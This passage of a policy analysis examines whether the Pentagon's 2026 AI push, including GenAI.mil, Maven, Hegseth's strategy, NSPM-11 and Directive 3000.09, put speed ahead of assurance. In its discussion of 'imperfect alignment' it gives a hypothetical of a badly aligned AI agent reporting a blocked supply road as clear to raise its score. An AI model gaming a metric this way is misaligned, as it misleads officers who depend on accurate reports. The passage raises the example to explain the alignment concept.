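Bringing in a new supplier has taken far longer. GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with only Gemini. In February the Pentagon announced that ChatGPT would join it (Department of War, *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*). By June the expected date was early July (Kelley and Konkel 2026, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’*). ChatGPT arrived on 31 August along with xAI's Grok (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The Pentagon had also planned to include Anthropic's Claude, but a contract dispute prevented it.

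Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, attributes the wait for ChatGPT at least partly to "months of security testing", so the Pentagon evidently did not skip that step to save time. However, security testing mostly concerns whether a system protects sensitive data, and a secure chatbot can still give wrong answers. The delay also does not prove that the Pentagon has missed the 30-day target, since updating a model from an approved supplier should be quicker than admitting a new one. For outsiders to check whether it has met the target, the Pentagon would have to publish the date it deployed each model.

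Computing power may be a harder limit. At a conference in September 2026, Stanley said of the spread of AI into every product, "That scares me, mainly because of capacity." He wanted the department to choose models of the right size for each task (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). For many office tasks, that will be a smaller and cheaper model than the newest one.

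### GenAI.mil in numbers

About 80,000 people in the Pentagon used generative AI before GenAI.mil opened, and the platform passed one million users within two months. For the House hearing on 14 May 2026, Michael reported more than 1.4 million users and 65 million prompts in five months. Stanley reported 1.2 million users in his statement for the same hearing. Neither man dated his count, so Stanley's may have been older.

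GenAI.mil had almost 1.7 million users by early July, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026). Michael's deputy James Mazol still put the total at 1.7 million on 22 September, so growth seemed to have nearly stopped with a little over half the workforce signed up. Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a much higher number from a senior official. The two figures conflict if they count the same thing. The arrival of ChatGPT and Grok might explain a late jump, but only if Mazol was using an old total.

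Claims about daily use are less reliable. In June Michael said that 1.5 million people were "using AI every day", according to DefenseScoop (2026), but the number of prompts suggests that most were not. Dividing 65 million prompts by 1.4 million users gives about 46 each over five months, or roughly two a week. People who joined late had less time to write prompts, but that cannot explain such a low average if most users were active daily. In September Mazol estimated that about half a million people used the platform nearly every day. That is one in six of the Pentagon's three million personnel, and far more than the earlier total of 80,000 occasional and regular users.

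Counts of AI agents are also hard to reconcile. An official put the number at 100,000 in April, Stanley said more than 60,000 in May, and CDAO referred to "hundreds of thousands" in June. Even an accurate count would be a poor measure of the agents' value, because an employee can make one in a few minutes and never open it again.

All these figures measure use, not how often the models give wrong answers or how often staff notice. Popularity is weak evidence of quality here because managers have pushed the product. For example, a poster in the Pentagon strongly encouraged employees to use it. DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025) reports that early users had mixed reactions and many questions.

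### The Army's operations order

Michael's best example of GenAI.mil's use comes from the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which used it to write an operations order. Such an order tells every unit in a force what to do, where and when. For a corps, which commands several divisions, it can run to more than 2,000 pages. Michael testified that a team of technical writers used to need six to nine months to produce one, but that nine writers using GenAI.mil completed an order for an exercise in Latin America and the Caribbean in six weeks.

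That is between four and six and a half times as fast. The saving in labor is harder to work out. Nine people working for six weeks is 54 person-weeks of work, but Michael did not say how large the earlier teams were or whether the new order was as long as the old ones.

He also gave no measure of accuracy. In an order of this length, one wrong grid reference could send fuel trucks to the wrong valley, and two sections that assign the same bridge to different units at the same hour could block a road. Language models are prone to small, plausible errors like these. To test whether the faster order was as good, the Army could ask experienced officers to compare it with one from the old process, without telling them which was which, and count the mistakes in each. It could also record how many corrections units needed during the exercise. An exercise is a sensible place to try the method because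 mistakes there cause delays rather than deaths.

### Maven

The Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's most important AI system in combat, predates the new list. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 as an effort to detect and track objects and people in drone video, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Analysts at the time could spend sixteen hours a day watching such footage. Palantir supplies the current system, which combines many kinds of intelligence and operational data on a digital map.

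Stanley told Congress that Maven and a related data platform had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. He said the tools had cut targeting times "from days into seconds". In the same statement, he said the time needed to coordinate targeting in the Middle East had fallen from weeks to hours. These may be different steps, but he did not define either one. He also did not report how many targets the system or its users had misidentified, which matters at least as much as speed.

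In March 2026, Feinberg directed that Maven become a program of record, a status that brings stable funding, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Every combatant command was already using it. The number of users grew from more than 50,000 in May to more than 100,000 in September, by which time staff were also using it for logistics, supply chains and budgets. An official said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026).

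Michael's reorganization may have helped with this recent expansion, but it did not create the system. Engineers had spent years building it alongside military analysts, and much of that work took place while Trusted AI and Autonomy was still one of the critical technology areas.

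## Whether assurance gave way to speed

Most of the evidence that the Pentagon put speed ahead of assurance comes from Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026, not from the list Michael issued eight weeks earlier. Michael renamed the AI area and changed the official in charge of it, while Hegseth gave the whole department orders about risk, testing, waivers and contracts.

### "Imperfect alignment"

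Under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth told the Department of War to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ...". The department's text does not define "alignment", which has two common meanings.

AI researchers use "alignment" to mean how closely a system pursues the goals its developers and users intend. For example, if officers told an AI agent to keep a supply route open and scored it on how many days the route was open, a badly aligned agent might report a blocked road as clear to raise its score. If Hegseth meant alignment in this sense, he was explicitly putting speed above assurance by telling the department to field AI before engineers had solved such problems.

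In government documents, alignment often means agreement among offices, budgets and policies. If Hegseth meant it that way, he was saying that the Army and Navy should go ahead with overlapping projects instead of waiting for a common plan. The rest of the strategy gives this reading some support, because Hegseth used forms of the word twice more, once for a strategy "aligned with" the White House's AI Action Plan and once for guidance that "aligns with" his own orders. But the sentence comes in a passage about a race in military AI, where many readers would take the word in the technical sense.

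The sentence is too ambiguous to settle the question by itself. The orders that follow it are clearer.

### Testing and waivers

Hegseth called for a "wartime approach to blockers". He wanted to eliminate blockers to data sharing, permission to run software on military networks, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting, and hiring. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he counted testing rules among the obstacles. Read literally, though, eliminating blockers to testing could mean removing whatever holds it up, such as a shortage of test ranges. Hegseth did not order anyone to stop testing or name any test that the department should drop.

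He also told Michael to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive "non-statutory requirements", which are rules the Pentagon has made for itself in directives, manuals and memos. The board cannot waive duties that Congress has written into law, such as the research chief's duty to supervise developmental testing. But much of what governs AI is not in law. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI and its review process for autonomous weapons are both department policy, so the board appears able to waive them. Outsiders would need to see the board's waivers to know how often it has set aside a test.

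Hegseth favored "continuous field experimentation" over long testing before release. Operators would get AI tools early and give feedback "within days not years", and developers would then update the tools. This also gathers evidence, and it works well for some software, such as a writing assistant, because an officer can recognize a bad paragraph and report it. It works less well when users cannot see the error. If an image classifier misses trucks in snow, its operator may never learn that the trucks were there.

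The measures that Hegseth ordered for the Pace-Setting Projects have the same weakness, since he did not ask for error rates.

### Responsible AI and contract terms

Hegseth redefined "responsible AI" under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". He demanded that models have no ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and that suppliers not impose usage policies that limit lawful military applications. He gave the Chief Digital and AI Office 90 days to set benchmarks for "model objectivity", and the Pentagon's acquisition chief 180 days, until early July 2026, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

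A benchmark for truthful answers would measure one kind of error, so this part of the strategy overlaps with assurance, but the benchmark would not show whether a model can plan a convoy or recognize a tank. Hegseth's passage on responsible AI does not mention reliability, testing or human control. He did not repeal the older ethical principles by name, but he told the Chief Digital and AI Office to bring all existing AI policy into line with his memo.

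The contract language concerns who decides how the military may use a model. That is a separate question from whether the model works, though the two can overlap. A supplier that thinks its model is too unreliable to control a weapon can forbid that use, but "any lawful use" terms remove that check and leave the Pentagon to find the weakness through its own tests.

In February and March 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused new contract terms that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass domestic surveillance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk. Michael told the Senate Armed Services Committee in May that the existing contract also barred battle management, weapons development and the targeting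 of an enemy's military infrastructure, and that seven other companies had accepted "all lawful use" terms. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, asked why troops fighting Iran still had Claude if it was dangerous. Michael answered that the Pentagon had frozen the software so that Anthropic could not change it mid-battle. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), and the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

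### The people who check AI systems

GAO published an audit of the Pentagon's AI safeguards in October 2026. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says officials told the auditors that AI weapons and other projects do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines. *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026), from a small website called Bureaucracy Times, adds that the AI oversight office was 70 percent understaffed, that nearly half of the plan for putting responsible AI into practice was unfinished, and that the main coordinating council had gone months without meeting.

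These findings show that oversight was weak while Hegseth was pressing for faster fielding, but not that he or Michael caused the weakness. The Chief Digital and AI Office lost many staff in the 2025 workforce cuts, before the new list or the January strategy came out, and some of the unfinished work may already have been late under President Biden.

A proposed budget cut is more direct evidence. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees tests of whether weapons work in realistic combat conditions. The Pentagon's 2027 request would cut the office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. Neither Michael's list nor Hegseth's AI strategy contains an order for this cut, and Congress may reject it. If Congress agrees, the cut would matter more to assurance than the loss of the word "trusted" from a heading, because the office would have far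 less money to examine new weapons just as the number of AI-enabled ones grows.

### What the White House requires

The call for "secure and reliable" AI that Lopez cited in the November announcement is a single clause, with no test, office or deadline attached.

President Trump was much more specific in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) has four "pillars" for AI in national security: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under the third, agencies must make sure that the AI they adopt has these properties:

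- Reliability: the system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions.
- Robustness: it keeps up its performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside its intended operating conditions.
- Steerability: people can shape its internal behavior so that it pursues a given set of objectives.
- Controllability: people can monitor what it does and correct it.

Steerability is close to what AI researchers call alignment. Whatever Hegseth meant in January, a presidential order has therefore required the Pentagon since June to adopt only AI whose objectives people can shape.

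Trump also ordered "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification" and set deadlines for some of the work. By early October, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies were to submit standard test methods for AI in national security and a joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance. A separate plan for computing power was to include an AI test range, if Congress paid for it. White House officials will review the test methods before any publication, and parts of them may be classified, so the public will have difficulty judging how demanding they are.

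The same memorandum gives "assurance" a second meaning that has little to do with whether a model works. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Michael described this danger in the Anthropic dispute.

Trump also told agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and critics focused on this push for speed. The memorandum replaced a Biden-era one on the same subject, and Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift "from cautious governance first to speed of adoption first". The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, went further in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), arguing that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional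 rights and privacy. Neither criticism shows that the testing requirements are empty. Whether they have any effect depends on the methods the agencies produce.

In August the White House appended a list of critical technologies to its *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026). The entry on AI and autonomy has twelve subfields, including "interpretability and control" (interpretability is the study of how a model arrives at its output) and "adversarial robustness and AI security". Both belong to assurance research, but the strategy does not rank them above the others, which include swarms and autonomous command and control. The White House also asks agencies to make existing waivers easier to use, "including for technology testing and evaluation", while protecting safety and security. It thus supports research into safer AI but also wants fewer procedural hurdles for the systems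 that agencies are about to use.

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. These weapons can select and attack targets without further human action once a person has activated them. The current version of the directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. Its stated purposes include reducing the probability and consequences of failures.

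Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Developers must show that a weapon performs under realistic conditions, according to the Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*. Excerpts in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* call for controls that give clear feedback on a system's status and have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

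The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. Before the 2023 revision, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explained that a Pentagon organization proposing such a weapon must either pass a senior review or qualify for an exemption, as cyber weapons do. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* calls the review "incredibly rigorous". Michael Horowitz, the official who led the revision, told Breaking Defense in 2023 that it was "not a major policy change".

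In March 2019, more than six years after the directive first appeared, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet had to undergo the review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). A Pentagon expert said in August 2023 that the process had started but would not discuss which weapons were involved. The public record therefore does not show that Hegseth ended a busy system of reviews, though the directive may have discouraged developers from proposing risky weapons.

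### The Senate exchange and the missing revision

At the hearing on 19 May 2026, Senator Joni Ernst connected the directive to the planned expansion of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Ernst, who supports the expansion, said the department was also combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions "at a pace that DoD Directive 3000.09 was not designed to contemplate". She asked Michael if the Pentagon had formally reviewed whether its rules were keeping up.

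Michael replied that the directive "absolutely needs updating" because of new capabilities, new threats and lessons from the war with Iran, and that the Pentagon's policy office would lead the work. He gave the Senate Armed Services Committee two examples: autonomous systems that find and destroy naval mines, and a space-based interceptor for Golden Dome, which would have to hit a missile within about 90 seconds of launch, before it releases decoys. He did not say that assurance had given way to speed.

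Both examples are easier to defend than a drone that hunts people, because one involves a mine rather than a person and the other leaves only 90 seconds for a human decision. Michael said that autonomous weapons carry "different risk levels" and that the rules should account for them. A revision along these lines could relax the review for defensive systems while keeping or tightening it for weapons likely to kill civilians if they fail. It could also relax the review for all autonomous weapons. Michael did not say which he wanted, only that the rules should be "consistent with our values" and change more often.

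Less than three weeks later, Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the order puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December 2026.

Analysts disagree about how much the revision should change. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the existing definitions need only an update. *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Depending on the wording, that could bring targeting software under the directive even when a person fires the weapon. Tests would then have to cover the data and software that lead to a strike as well as the missile or drone.

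Meanwhile, the Pentagon is moving ahead with the organization that will use the weapons, an Autonomous Warfare Command. Exactly two months after Hegseth proposed it, the leaders of Project Agincourt, the effort to set it up, issued a memo with near-term deadlines, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

### Reactions in Congress

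Members of Congress have argued more about weapons, contracts and the directive than about Michael's list. No senator at the May hearing asked him why the AI area's name no longer included "trusted".

Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, told NOTUS in June for its article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that he did not want the Pentagon to "move so fast" that it ignored the consequences. He feared that taking humans out of decisions to kill would make it easier to go to war. Gallego had written to Hegseth about the revision but had not yet received an answer. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that the military ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions".

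That assurance is stronger than the written policy. According to CSIS, the earlier version of the directive did not require a human in the loop, and the phrase appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy. "Appropriate levels of human judgment" can include a commander's decision to launch a weapon that later picks its own target. The official may have described current practice accurately, but the Pentagon could change it without breaking its own rule.

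A human in the loop also will not always catch bad information. NOTUS reported that US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school in Iran early in the war because reportedly outdated data labeled it a military facility. Although the report does not establish that an AI system chose the target, it shows why testers need to check the data behind a target list, since a person who approves a strike from the same old record can make the same mistake.

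Elissa Slotkin, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, asked Michael how the United States could keep its values and still win an AI race against China. She had introduced a bill to keep humans involved in life-and-death decisions, forbid AI from launching nuclear weapons and restrict domestic surveillance. Michael talked about chips, electric power, investment and the theft of American models, but did not say whether he supported the limits in her bill.

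Some of the people closest to the subject are less worried. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, told NOTUS that any policy could be out of date within six months and that the Pentagon has to respond to what its adversaries do. Horowitz, now out of government, said he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, whatever happens to the directive. He would still like Congress to pass a law requiring human judgment over the use of force.

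The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2027 on 10 June. The draft encourages the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI, according to the Arms Control Association, but it would require that operators be able to supervise and stop a system, and that the system record how it selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to log failures and near misses in a central repository, which would supply some of the evidence on errors that Hegseth's measures leave out.

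The draft would also add criteria for testing and turn the directive's review process into law, so the Barrier Removal Board could no longer waive the review. The committee gave the job of checking that the weapons work against "adaptive adversaries" to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut by two-thirds.
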